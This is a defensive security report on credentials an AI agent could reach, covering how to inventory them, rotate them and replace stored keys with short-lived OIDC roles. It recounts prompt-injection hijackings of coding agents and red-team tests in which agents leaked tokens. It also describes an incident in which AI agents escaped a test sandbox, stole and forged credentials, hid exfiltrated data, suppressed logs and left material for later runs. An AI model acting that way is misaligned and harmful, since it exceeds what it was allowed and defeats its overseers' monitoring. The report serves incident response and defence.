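# Replacing the credentials an AI agent could reach: short-lived OIDC roles and manual key rotation

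## What credentials an AI agent holds and why reach counts as compromise

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or the programming interfaces of other services. Most of those services require proof of permission, which the agent gives by using credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that a person or system made available to it. If an attacker hijacks the agent, or the agent goes outside its task without any attacker, responders have to decide which credentials they can still trust. The agent's reachable credentials are those it could have read, used or obtained during the run, meaning one execution on one task from start to shutdown. The cautious rule is to trust none of them and replace them all, whether or not a log shows that anyone took them.

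The work needed to replace credentials depends mostly on where they came from. If someone created a key manually, it has to be replaced by hand everywhere it is used. The main alternative is OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one system verify signed statements of identity issued by another. A build pipeline can use OIDC to get new credentials for each run and let them expire afterwards, which leaves much less to replace.

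### Where the authority comes from

An agent often inherits credentials that were already on the machine. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposal for keeping agents' keys in secure hardware, lists what a coding agent typically finds in a developer's environment: an SSH key for logging in to remote machines and code hosts, an access token for GitHub, a cloud command-line profile, and a token for npm, the registry of JavaScript packages. Nobody granted these to the agent specifically. It runs under the developer's account, so it can read what the developer's other programs can read.

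On a build server, an agent usually gets credentials through environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. GitHub's *Compromised runners*, a guide to what attackers can do on the machines that execute GitHub Actions build jobs, warns that any command on such a machine can print a secret held in a variable. If the job's author instead puts the secret directly into a command, the machine stores the resulting script on disk, where the secret can be read. Each job also automatically receives a token for its own repository, so an agent in a build job has at least one credential even if nobody configured any.

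Credentials are also commonly stored in files. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) covers 14 popular AI tools, many of which keep credentials as plain text at predictable paths in the user's home directory. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025) reports that any user of the machine could read the default configuration files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code. These files can hold credentials for tool servers, which are programs that let an agent use functions in an outside service, usually through a shared interface called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When the developer opens the application, it starts the tool server and passes it whatever credentials the file contains. Moving the server into a container adds little protection, because the secret still has to get into the container, and anyone who can inspect the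 container's settings can read it.

Cloud machines have another source of credentials, which is easy to forget because no file or variable shows it. A virtual machine can query a local metadata service about itself, and the replies can include temporary credentials that carry the machine's permissions. *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* (packetmischief.ca, 2023) quotes a warning in Amazon's documentation that "potentially any software running on the instance" can view this data. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, later added a version of the service that requires software to open a session before making requests. This helps against several ways of tricking a machine into making the request, but an agent with a shell can open a session like any other program on the machine.

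An agent can also hold credentials for connected accounts. When a person authorizes an agent to use their mail or their company wiki, the agent's software stores a refresh token, which it can repeatedly exchange for new access tokens. In the remote tool servers that Winterford and colleagues assessed, the agent got the same access as the person who authorized it.

The available counts suggest that most agent credentials have not yet moved to temporary ones and that manually created keys are still common. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, the standard for delegating limited access. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite 45.6% as the share of organizations that run agents on shared keys. Help Net Security's interview with a security company's chief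 executive, *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, reports that 51% of chatbots' external actions use hard-coded credentials. These figures measure different things, so their agreement around one half is probably a coincidence, and the 51% comes from a vendor with a commercial interest in the problem.

### Bearer tokens, lifetimes and ways to end them

Nearly every credential above is a bearer token or behaves like one. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A copy therefore works as well as the original. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that, as a result, a service receiving a static key cannot tell whether a call comes from the intended agent,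 from a compromised machine, or from an agent induced to make it by someone else's text. An SSH key works differently because the private half is never sent to the server, but an agent that can read the key file can still copy it, so a responder faces the same problem.

A long-lived credential, such as a cloud access key that an administrator created last year, works for months or until someone disables it. A short-lived credential expires by itself within minutes or hours. For example, GitHub issues each build job a token that expires when the job ends.

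There are three ways for a credential to stop working, and people mix them up in ways that matter after an incident:

- **Expiry** needs nobody to act. The credential has an end date and the service refuses it afterwards.
- **Rotation** means replacing a credential with a new one and disabling the old one. A team that creates the new key and leaves the old one active has done nothing about a stolen copy.
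- **Revocation** makes a credential stop working before its expiry, whether or not a successor exists.

An older hardening guide from GitHub recommends rotating secrets periodically to shorten the time a compromised one stays valid. This helps against thefts nobody has noticed. After a known incident, protection comes from disabling the old key, and the new key only lets work continue. Deleting a secret from the pipeline's settings removes one stored copy but neither rotates nor revokes the secret, so the service still accepts any other copy.

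### A coding agent in a build pipeline

This report uses the example of a company that runs a coding agent as a job in its GitHub Actions build pipeline and keeps its cloud resources on AWS. The agent has to edit one repository, read one test database, and upload finished builds to one storage bucket. Someone created four credentials by hand and saved them in the pipeline's settings, and each run receives all four as environment variables.

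| Credential | Why the pipeline has it | What a copy would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud access key | Reading the test database and uploading builds | Anything the key permits in the cloud account, from any machine |
| Repository token | Pushing edits | Changing source code that later builds will include |
| Package-publishing token | Releasing the finished package | Shipping altered code to everyone who installs the package |
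| Model API key | Paying for calls to the language model | Running up charges on the company's account |

All four credentials are long-lived. The agent never needs the publishing token for its task. The token is there because the same pipeline also makes releases, and nobody separated the two jobs.

### The case for presuming compromise

Suppose that in one run this agent pushes a change nobody asked for, and the transcript shows no sign that it accessed the publishing token. Should the team replace the token anyway?

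One reason to count reach as compromise is that the agent reads text written by strangers, and that text can steer it. In prompt injection, the agent reads an issue or a web page for its task and then follows instructions hidden inside. Ganesan describes a 2026 incident, called Comment and Control, in which the victims were in nearly the same position as in the example. A crafted pull-request title hijacked several coding agents running in build pipelines, and they leaked repository secrets through the code host itself. In a 2025 case, a malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents, because one token covered every repository the user could reach. Neither attacker needed a login on the machine, because being able to write the title or the issue in effect gave them the agent's access.

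Agents also misuse access with no attacker involved. The best-known demonstration is *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026), from the threat intelligence team at Okta, an identity management company. The team tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform launched in November 2025, with several underlying models. In one test, an agent running on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model built without the usual safeguards, had to fill in an inquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. It put its entire store of email addresses, passwords, API keys and GitHub access tokens into the email field. Its setup instructions mentioned a credential tool, but nobody had asked it to reveal credentials.

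That model is an easy target, and few companies would choose it for production. The tests on mainstream models are more informative:

- An agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing an IT helpdesk administrator, retrieved a Wi-Fi password from the Mac's password store and sent it out over Telegram. The user had earlier told the computer to always allow access to certain items.
- An agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had full access to a computer, and the testers assumed that an attacker had taken over the owner's Telegram account, through which the owner gave it orders. It ended up disclosing an OAuth token in the chat, although it had earlier agreed that the token should not appear there.
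- In another test, an agent handed over the refresh token for a test Gmail account when asked, and then warned that the token was now exposed and that the user should revoke it.

Kirk and Daly also report that Claude-based agents often noticed suspicious requests and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation, and that one refused to write code that would have exposed live credentials. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, Kirk says that tricking an agent takes "long and slow" work. Okta's account gives no success rates, and the tests are a handful of staged scenarios from a company with a commercial interest in the results, so they don't show how often agents can be tricked. They do show that a refusal in one conversation is weak evidence that an agent will refuse in the next, so a responder would need better evidence to justify leaving a key in place.

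The third reason is that secrets end up in transcripts during ordinary work, without an attacker or a disobedient agent. *Soei* (2026), which describes a system for recording agents' activity, examined 45 sessions from one developer and found credential-like strings in 16 of them. Of the 1,326 records containing these strings, only 44 were prompts typed by a human. The rest were the agent's own messages (654) and the arguments it passed to tools (628), so the agent was repeating secrets and putting them into commands. Most of the matches are loose, but 208 of them, in 11 sessions, were high-confidence and came from five distinct tokens. One developer's results don't generalize very far, but the same thing can happen to other developers. In an example from *SlotGuard* (2026), a debugging command listed the running processes, including one with a cloud key in its command line, and the key went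 into the transcript bound for the model provider. The key's safety then depends on everyone who can read that transcript.

Logs rarely prove that a secret was not read. A log of cloud activity shows calls made with a key, so it does not reveal a thief who has copied the key but not yet used it. AWS's *Unsecured Credentials* also notes that the default event history holds 90 days of management events. The agent's transcript has a different gap. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 agent sessions both as prompts, tool descriptions and transcripts, and as a trace of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. They then tested how well ten detectors could pick out the attacked sessions, scoring each detector by the chance that it ranks a random attacked session above a random clean one.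 Random guessing would score 0.5.

For attacks in which a tool reads a credential and writes it to a log without either step appearing in the transcript, the detectors averaged 0.586 on the transcript-level evidence and 0.976 on the system calls. For plainer credential reads, they averaged 0.876 on the transcript-level evidence, so transcripts can help find some thefts but can't reliably rule them out. A team that never recorded system calls lacks the better evidence. In the running example, even a full trace could not rule out a read, because the four credentials arrive as environment variables, which a program reads from its own memory without a system call.

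So the team should replace the publishing token, even though the probability that it leaked is unknown and may well be low. Replacing a token that nobody copied would waste only a few hours of work, but if someone did copy it and it stays active, they could use it months later, when nobody will connect the event with this run.

### The cost of replacing everything

People who run production systems reasonably object to this rule because emergency replacement breaks things. GitHub warns that workflows built on one person's access token stop working when that person leaves the organization, and that the cause can be hard to track down. Winterford and colleagues describe the same problem with static tokens in general, where deleting the account behind a token often breaks the integration that depended on it. Disabling a shared key also breaks every forgotten job that used it. A rushed replacement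 of dozens of keys could do more damage than the agent did, and most of those keys were probably never copied.

Those facts affect when to replace each credential, but the presumption of compromise determines which credentials go on the list and what justifies removing one. A credential can come off if, for example, the agent had no path to it or it has since expired, but not because nobody saw signs of theft. The order of replacement then depends on what someone could do with a copy, how long the copy would keep working, and what would break if the credential stopped working immediately.

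A team can suspend an agent's identity instead of deleting it, and find out afterwards what depends on it. Surapani and colleagues propose that an agent's identity should have four states (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that stopping an agent doesn't mean erasing it or its audit records. The team should issue a new credential before lifting the suspension, since otherwise any stolen copy of the old one will work again.

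In the running example, the team replaces the publishing token first, because someone with a copy could reach every user of the package, and disabling it delays only releases, which can wait a day. The repository token comes next, for similar reasons. The cloud key is harder to replace if other jobs share it. In that case, the team may create a second key, move the jobs to it, and only then disable the first. During those hours, the team would watch for unfamiliar use of the first key and accept that a thief could still use it. The model API key can probably come last if the account has a spending limit.

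## Listing every credential the agent could reach

The four credentials in the example pipeline are only the start of the list, because one credential often gives access to others. A cloud key may give access to a password store, and one of those passwords may open a server with more keys in its configuration files. Anyone who copied the cloud key could have reached all of these, so the responders have to list them too.

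### The procedure

1. Write down every credential the agent could read during the run, from environment variables, files, the machine's metadata service and connected accounts.
2. For each one, work out which other credentials its holder could read, and which new ones its holder could mint, meaning issue.
3. Add those to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new entries until a pass adds nothing.

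The inventory is a transitive closure. If the cloud key opens the password store and the store contains a server password, the server password belongs in the inventory even though it was never on the agent's machine. Formally, let C₀ be the set of credentials readable from the run, and for any set C, let F(C) be C plus every credential that someone holding all of C could read or mint. The inventory is the set at which the sequence C₀, F(C₀), F(F(C₀)), … stops growing.

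F takes the whole set of credentials as input because some only work in combination. A token for a private code server may be useless outside the company's network unless its holder also has a key to the VPN, the encrypted connection into that network.

The sequence has to stop because a company has a finite number of credentials. However, someone with a signing key can produce any number of valid tokens, so the key gets one row that covers everything those tokens could open.

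Step 2 should use permissions rather than activity logs, because it concerns what a credential's holder could have done. The team should use the permissions that applied during the run, because if someone has tightened them since, the current settings will make the list too short.

### The list for the example pipeline

The starting list has five entries, since GitHub also gives each job a token for its own repository. Suppose the cloud access key can read the company's secret store on AWS, which holds the test database's password. The key's holder can also ask AWS for temporary credentials. The repository token allows pushes, so its holder could change a script that another job runs so that it prints that job's secrets. The other job uses an SSH key to deploy new versions of the company's software to a staging server for testing.

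The first pass therefore adds three credentials. The second adds a key for an email service, stored in a configuration file on the staging server. That key can only send mail, so the third pass adds nothing and the list is finished.

| Credential | Where found | What it opens | Lifetime | Owner | How to disable it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud access key | Environment variable | Secret store, test database, build bucket, new temporary credentials | Until disabled | Cloud team | Deactivate it in AWS |
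| Repository token | Environment variable | The repository and, through changed scripts, other jobs' secrets | Months | Developer who created it | Delete it on GitHub |
| Package-publishing token | Environment variable | Releases of the package | Until disabled | Release manager | Revoke it at the package registry |
| Model API key | Environment variable | Paid calls to the model | Until disabled | Team that runs the agent | Delete it in the provider's console |
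| Job's own repository token | Issued by GitHub for the job | The same repository | Until the job ends | Pipeline team | Stop the job |
| Temporary cloud credentials | Minted with the cloud key | Much of what the cloud key opens | Hours | Cloud team | Deny the underlying user's permissions until they expire |
| Test database password | Secret store | Test data | Until changed | Database administrator | Change it and close open connections |
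| Staging SSH key | Deployment job's secrets | Staging server | Until removed | Operations team | Remove its public half from the server |
| Email-service key | File on the staging server | Sending mail as the company | Until disabled | Product team | Delete it in the service's console |

Four of the nine rows list credentials that were never in the agent's environment. The owner column matters most for these. The product team, for example, may never have heard of the agent, but only they know what will break when the email key stops working.

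The lifetime column lets the team cross off the job's own token once the job has ended. Credentials obtained with that token can still work after it expires, so any long-lived secret that someone could have read with it stays on the list.

### The credentials taken from Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to build a much larger inventory in July 2026. Agents running on OpenAI's models had left an isolated test environment and exploited software flaws to run code on Hugging Face's production machines. Those machines run Kubernetes, which manages software across a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is a node, each program runs in a unit called a pod, and the cluster stores passwords and keys in objects called secrets.

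OpenAI, in its technical report on the incident, describes several kinds of stolen credentials. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) adds details from Hugging Face's own account. Delinea sells credential-management products, so the facts it quotes are more useful here than its recommendations. Together they cover:

- cloud credentials, including AWS keys in a program's environment variables and temporary credentials belonging to the node it ran on
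- cluster credentials, including the token that Kubernetes gives each pod by default and the contents of secret objects
- a VPN key, with which the agents enrolled devices in Hugging Face's private network 181 times
- a source-code key, with which they changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request that ended without a merge
- credentials for the company's messaging platform
- a database password with no expiry, and a key for signing identity tokens.

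Some of these credentials had their full effect only when used together. OpenAI reports that the agents used VPN credentials to get around the network protections on Hugging Face's code repositories.

Step 2 has to include minting because the agents used the signing key to forge tokens. Delinea reports that these tokens were only seen being used to read the agents' own private datasets, whereas OpenAI describes an agent using one to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. Whichever is right, the key's row has to cover everything such a token could have opened.

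Delinea divides the intrusion into twelve steps and labels four as reads of credentials and two as minting. The other six are entry, code execution or the use of a credential. Delinea also claims that ten steps were reads and two were minting, which would fit the procedure above almost perfectly, but its own labels contradict that count. The agents first read the node's credentials from the metadata service, used them to identify themselves to the cluster as the node, and then minted tokens for programs with broader permissions. With those tokens and full control of the node, they read the cluster's secret objects.

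The figure of 136 harvested secrets comes from one of those objects. Delinea takes the number from Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026), and applies it to a single production object that held 136 keys. It isn't a total for the intrusion, because the agents also took credentials from other places. It may overstate how many working credentials the object held, because Kubernetes uses "key" for the name of each entry in a secret object, and some entries may have been ordinary settings.

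### The connector secret and the node credential

The credential with the widest access belonged to a connector, part of the tool that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters. According to OpenAI, an agent used a pod's token to read this credential shortly before midnight on 11 July. Around midnight, it used the credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations.

The sources differ on how much control the agents gained over the 54 destinations they could list. OpenAI describes the access at this step as equivalent to an administrator's but limited to reading an inventory. Delinea says that the agent became an administrator on two clusters within one second and reached most of the clusters that accepted the same credential. Hugging Face had shared that credential across clusters and given it the highest level of permission, which made one stolen credential "cluster-admin everywhere," in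 the company's words as quoted by Delinea.

The disagreement hardly matters for an inventory, because a responder would have to treat every cluster behind the connector as open and repeat step 2 for the secrets inside each one.

Another agent in the same incident, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, obtained temporary credentials for one production node. OpenAI reports that these let the agent read that node and its pod, but that Kubernetes blocked its attempts to get wider listings or read secrets. The row for these credentials would have been much shorter than the connector's, and the credentials would have expired on their own.

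Node credentials could lead to secrets even though they could not read them directly. The agent that minted tokens for other programs also started from a node's identity, and Delinea reports that those tokens lasted 24 hours. Kubernetes normally lets a node request tokens for the pods it is running, which probably explains this path to the secrets. A responder who recorded only the refused requests would have missed it.

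### What Hugging Face rotated

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company had already revoked and rotated the credentials it knew were affected, and had begun a broader rotation of secrets as a precaution. The company also recommended that users rotate their access tokens.

According to Delinea's summary of the later timeline, Hugging Face rotated all the tokens and credentials its infrastructure used, including VPN keys, cloud keys, database credentials and signing keys. As a precaution, it did so even on clusters that the agents had never accessed. Replacing only the stolen credentials would have required less, but replacing every reachable one might have required almost as much. If many clusters accept one shared credential, anyone who has it can reach them all.

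The first round had one outside check. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already rotated two of them. This is encouraging, but it can't show that the first round was complete, because OpenAI doesn't say how many Hugging Face credentials it found.

### Evidence that shortens or lengthens the list

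Refused requests are among the few log entries that can help shorten the list. Delinea reports that Hugging Face's systems denied 84 operations against its credential store and cluster keys. They also denied every attempt to change cloud resources through the node's role, though the agent had marked the destructive calls as trial runs. Each denial is good evidence that one identity could not perform one action at that time. A credential comes off the list only if the agent had no other way to reach it.

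Network barriers can also keep a system out of the agent's reach. The agent never reached the main production database because a private connection and an address allowlist blocked it. A team can leave such a system off its credential list if nothing else on the list would get someone past the barrier.

Successful requests mostly add credentials to the list or change their order. For example, temporary node credentials from Hugging Face turned up at two outside hosting providers. Use of a credential from an address where it doesn't belong is strong evidence that someone copied it, so the team should move it to the top of the list and check everything it gave access to.

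A secret store's audit log may record every read, so it offers the strongest argument for an exception to the presumption of compromise. If the log shows that nobody read the test database's password during or after the run, the password can reasonably move down the list. Removing it would require proof that no readable copy existed elsewhere, because secrets often exist outside the store too. GitLab (2026), in an announcement about its own secret store, describes a setup in which a program uses one token to fetch secrets and write them into a Kubernetes cluster. An agent inside the cluster could then read the copies without contacting the store, whose log would presumably show only the program that made them. GitLab also warns that secrets often leak through the state files of Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud resources.

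Transcripts can only add credentials to the list, and a simple search of them may miss some. Hugging Face's first automated scan of the captured traffic found very few secrets because the agent had split, scrambled and compressed its data. When the investigators reproduced that method, they recovered roughly four times as many. Analyzing transcripts can also create new copies of the credentials in them. Hugging Face kept the credentials in its logs within its own environment by running an AI model on its own infrastructure to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and map the credentials touched.

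An agent can reach credentials that other runs have left in shared storage. OpenAI had given many test workloads the same credential for Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and agents used the server to leave messages and files for each other. One agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the server for later runs to use. On 19 July, agents running on a different model recovered signing-key material from a part of the cache that anyone could read, and used it to forge an administrator token. An inventory limited to one run would have missed those credentials, because different runs found and used them.

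The example company should therefore check whether its agent shares a build cache with other jobs, and whether each job runs on a new machine or a reused one. A reused machine may hold secrets from earlier jobs, and a program the agent left running could read the secrets of later ones. If the machine is reused, the starting list has to include every secret that any job left on it or received there after the agent's run.

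### Unknown copies, suppliers and missing logs

An inventory of credentials doesn't show how many copies of each exist. OpenAI's agents copied temporary node credentials into a Hugging Face dataset that was public at the time, and they kept other credentials in the account where OpenAI later found them. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* carries a report by outside researchers who found two public repositories the agents had used for storage. The researchers catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510, including largely intact stolen files. Those uploads cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

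Disabling a password or token at the service that accepts it makes every copy useless, so responders don't have to find each one. This doesn't work for a key that encrypts data, because someone who has both the key and a copy of the encrypted files can read them forever. Responders should therefore mark such keys separately in the list.

Old leaks are harder to deal with, because an agent with internet access may find a company's credential that nobody there knows is public. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey reports finding 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets. His company makes a tool for finding secrets, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but the 14 credentials in the July incident came from this kind of place. Strictly speaking, every secret the agent could find online belongs in C₀, but in practice a team can only search the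 likely places for its own.

Suppliers also hold copies of credentials. Heaton (2026), in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*, summarizes six disclosures of leaked secrets from one week in October. Railway, which hosts applications, told every customer to replace all the secrets in their environment variables because an intruder may have read some of them. At Zeabur, a smaller hosting platform, an attacker used the company's own leaked credentials to get in and read about 3.2 million environment-variable records from 321,810 accounts. Zeabur had rotated its credentials after an earlier breach in August but missed its administrator tokens, which had no expiry and hadn't changed since January 2024. Heaton's account suggests that the attacker got in with those tokens, though he doesn't quite say so.

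The "where found" column should therefore name every supplier that holds a copy of the credential, as well as where the agent found it. For the model API key in the example, that might include a service that routes calls to different models. The supplier will need the new key before the old one stops working, and if the supplier later has a leak, the key would go back on the list.

Logs may be missing because nobody kept them or because the agent avoided making them. According to Delinea, the agents ran the VPN software with settings that kept its identity in memory and stopped it from sending logs to its maker. Dubach adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the logs investigators reviewed doesn't prove nothing left the environment.

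Where a record is missing, the cautious choice is to assume the widest access the credential could have had. If the example company can't tell what its cloud key was allowed to read on the day of the run, it should assume the key could read the whole secret store. The single row for the test database's password would then become a row for every secret in the store, and the company would have to repeat step 2 for each one.

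## How OIDC federation gives one run a temporary role

With OIDC federation, the example company's pipeline doesn't have to store a cloud access key. The company first configures AWS to trust identity tokens that GitHub signs, and each run then exchanges its own token for temporary credentials. Those credentials carry the permissions of a role, a named set of permissions that a workload can take on for a limited time.

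### The exchange, step by step

An administrator sets this up once. They register GitHub in the AWS account as an issuer, meaning a system whose signed tokens AWS will consider. They also create a role with a trust policy, the rule for which tokens a workload may exchange for that role. After that, every run goes through the same steps:

1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub fills it with claims, which are statements about the job such as its repository and branch, and signs them with a private key.
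2. The job sends the token to AWS's token service and names the role it wants. According to AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the reference page for this request, the caller needs no AWS credentials to make it.
3. The token service fetches GitHub's public keys. Segat (2026), in *Federating Trust Perimeters*, explains that an OIDC issuer publishes a document at a standard address, and that this document gives the location of the keys.
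4. The service uses the right public key to check that GitHub signed the token and that nobody has changed it since. It also checks that the token hasn't expired, and compares the issuer, audience and subject with the trust policy.
5. If everything matches, the service returns an access key ID, a secret key and a session token. The job uses the three together to sign its requests to AWS until they expire.

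GitHub keeps the private key that signs identity tokens, so the agent can't make its own. Like any other program in the job, the agent can request a token during its run, but GitHub fills in the claims.

AWS's activity log can record the token's subject for each exchange. The subject normally identifies a repository and a branch, which many runs share, so the job should also pass its run number as the session name, which is logged too. But the caller chooses that name, so if a hijacked agent made the request itself, responders couldn't rely on the name and would have to compare the time of the exchange with GitHub's own record of runs.

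### A token and a policy that accepts it

Suppose the company's organization on GitHub is called `example-org` and the agent works on a repository called `web-app`. A run that starts from the main branch at 09:00 UTC on 7 October 2026 might get a token with these claims:

| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The web address of `token.actions.githubusercontent.com` | The issuer, GitHub's token system for build jobs |
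| `aud` | `sts.amazonaws.com` | The audience, meaning the service that should accept the token |
| `sub` | `repo:example-org@123456/web-app@456789:ref:refs/heads/main` | The subject, here a repository and a branch |
| `exp` | `1791363900` | The expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 09:05 UTC |
| `jti` | `a1c5f0e2-3b7d-4e61-9c0a-5d2f8b7e4410` | A unique identifier for this token |

The numbers after each `@` are permanent IDs that GitHub gives to the organization and the repository. The five-minute lifetime follows the sample token in GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*. It limits only how long someone has to exchange the token for AWS credentials, which have a separate and usually much longer lifetime.

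This trust policy accepts the token:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
    "Principal": {
      "Federated": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:oidc-provider/token.actions.githubusercontent.com"
    },
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:example-org@123456/web-app@456789:ref:refs/heads/main",
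        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

`Principal` names the registered issuer, and `Action` permits the exchange. The two lines under `StringEquals` require an exact match on the audience and the subject. By default, GitHub sets the audience to the URL of the repository's owner, but it tells users of the official AWS login step to register `sts.amazonaws.com` instead. The audience check prevents anyone from presenting AWS with a token that the job requested for another service.

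Now suppose the same workflow runs because someone opened a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes. GitHub then ends the subject with `:pull_request` instead of the branch. The signature is still valid, the token hasn't expired and the audience is correct, but the subject no longer matches the one in the policy, so AWS denies the request for credentials.

The agent can't fix this by editing the token's subject, because the signature would no longer match and AWS would reject the token as invalid. If the agent presents an otherwise valid token after 09:05, AWS returns an expired-token error, and the job has to request another from GitHub.

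### AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Entra

The other large cloud providers offer the same exchange with different rules for matching tokens. Microsoft's version belongs to Entra, its identity service.

| Provider | What an administrator can match for GitHub | What receives the permissions |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Audience, subject and ten other claims, including repository ID, branch and environment | A role |
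| Google Cloud | Any claim in the token | The outside identity itself, or a service account, which is an account for software |
| Microsoft Entra | A subject string, plus permanent IDs in a preview feature | The application registered in Entra |

AWS (2026) announced the ten extra claims on February 2, when it said trust policies could test claims specific to GitHub, Google, CircleCI and Oracle's cloud. Before that, a policy for GitHub mostly had to rely on the subject claim, so anything worth checking had to be in that one string.

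According to Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with deployment pipelines*, an administrator first writes a condition for which tokens to accept, such as `assertion.repository_owner=='ORGANIZATION' && assertion.ref=='refs/heads/main'`. The administrator then grants permissions, for example on a storage bucket, to one subject or to every identity with a certain attribute. A condition that admits the whole organization isn't necessarily a mistake if each grant names one repository.

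For GitHub, Google suggests a condition that tests the organization's name, which can later belong to someone else, but its suggested condition for GitLab tests a permanent group ID. A team using GitHub can also test a permanent ID, `repository_owner_id`, which Google lists among the available claims.

In Entra, an administrator enters the expected subject in a federated credential. This credential is part of an application's registration and contains no secret. Microsoft expects its own hosted agents to work similarly. Datadog's detection rule for Azure logs, *Azure agent identity authenticated with a client secret*, raises an alert if one of these agents signs in with a stored secret, because they should use certificates or federated credentials. A company could write a similar alert for its own agent after removing the old keys.

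On AWS, the temporary credentials last one hour by default. The caller can request any duration from 15 minutes to the role's maximum, which an administrator sets between 1 and 12 hours. After an incident, responders should assume the maximum, because a hijacked agent can request 12 hours from a role that allows it even if the workflow normally requests one. Teams on Google Cloud or Azure should inventory the expiry time returned with each credential rather than use AWS's figures.

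### Token exchange and SPIFFE

The token service on AWS or Google Cloud exchanges GitHub's tokens for credentials that the cloud's other services, such as storage, already accept. Segat traces this idea to RFC 8693, an OAuth extension that standardizes token exchange. OIDC fixed a common token format from the start, but OAuth left the format to each implementer for years, so one organization's services often couldn't read another's tokens. With an exchange, only the token service has to read the foreign format.

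Segat describes RFC 8693 as central to workload identity federation, which Google introduced under that name in 2021. AWS follows the same pattern with its own request and parameters. In either case, an administrator has to register each outside issuer individually, so a run can't use federation to get access to a cloud where its pipeline's issuer isn't registered.

A company that runs agents on its own machines, without GitHub, needs another source of identity tokens. SPIFFE, an open specification for workload identity, is one option. In SPIRE, its reference implementation, a central server verifies each machine. A helper program on that machine then queries the operating system or Kubernetes to identify the process making a request. It gives that process a short-lived signed identity document, so nobody has to put a secret on the machine for each program.

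Otsuka and colleagues point out that SPIFFE proves which process is running but not what the process will do. GitHub's tokens have the same limit. If a malicious issue hijacks the agent halfway through its task, the job, repository and branch stay the same, so the agent still qualifies for the role. Federation therefore doesn't detect a hijacking, but it means the company doesn't need a permanent key that the hijacker could copy.

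### Missing subjects and wildcards

By default, GitHub signs tokens for all its customers under one issuer address, so a valid signature proves only that some job on GitHub requested the token. The trust policy has to specify whose jobs to accept. Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build system, gives each customer a separate issuer address, so Google requires no extra condition for it. GitHub's enterprise customers can switch to their own issuer address, which lets their cloud account refuse tokens from everyone else on GitHub.

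The most dangerous mistake is to leave out the subject condition. AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)* warns that without it, jobs in organizations the account owner doesn't control can assume the role. An attacker would need the role's identifier, but companies don't usually keep it secret.

AWS now refuses to save a new or edited policy for GitHub if the subject condition is missing, empty or only a wildcard. This check has gaps:

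- AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* explains that AWS doesn't apply the check to existing policies until someone changes them, so an old role can stay open to all of GitHub. For HCP Terraform, the hosted version of Terraform, AWS also refuses the exchange itself if the policy doesn't test the subject.
- The value `repo:*` isn't only a wildcard, so by AWS's description it would pass, although it matches every repository on GitHub.

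A team should therefore read the policy of every role that trusts GitHub, starting with the oldest. Google has a similar check, which requires a condition that refers to the issuer's claims. In *GitHub and workload-identity-pools providers create-oidc INVALID_ARGUMENT error*, a forum post, a user gets an error for trying to connect GitHub without one.

Narrower wildcards are allowed and common. In an AWS policy that uses `StringLike` instead of `StringEquals`, an asterisk stands for any text. *Sleeper Squats*, by a researcher at BoostSecurity, which sells pipeline security, describes policies that accept any branch of a repository as extremely common, and policies that accept a whole organization as even more common. It gives no counts, but AWS's setup form makes organization-wide policies easy to create, since it requires an organization but fills in wildcards for the repository and branch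 if the administrator leaves them blank.

An organization-wide policy makes the role available to anyone who can write to any of the organization's repositories because, as BoostSecurity notes, they can add a workflow that requests it. In the example, if the agent's repository token allows changes to workflow files, the agent could push a new branch with a workflow that assumes a role intended for releases. A responder would have to add that role to the inventory, even though the agent's own job never used it.

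The company should name the exact repository and branch. It should also protect that branch so that the agent can't push to it without review, because an exact match on `main` adds little security if the agent can change `main` by itself.

### Reused names

GitHub's older subject format contains names but no IDs, as in `repo:example-org/web-app:ref:refs/heads/main`. If the company renames or deletes its organization, somebody else can register the old name and create a repository called `web-app`. Under that format, the new owner would get tokens with the subject that the company's policy accepts. BoostSecurity credits the researcher Tal Skverer with reporting this weakness to the affected vendors in February 2025.

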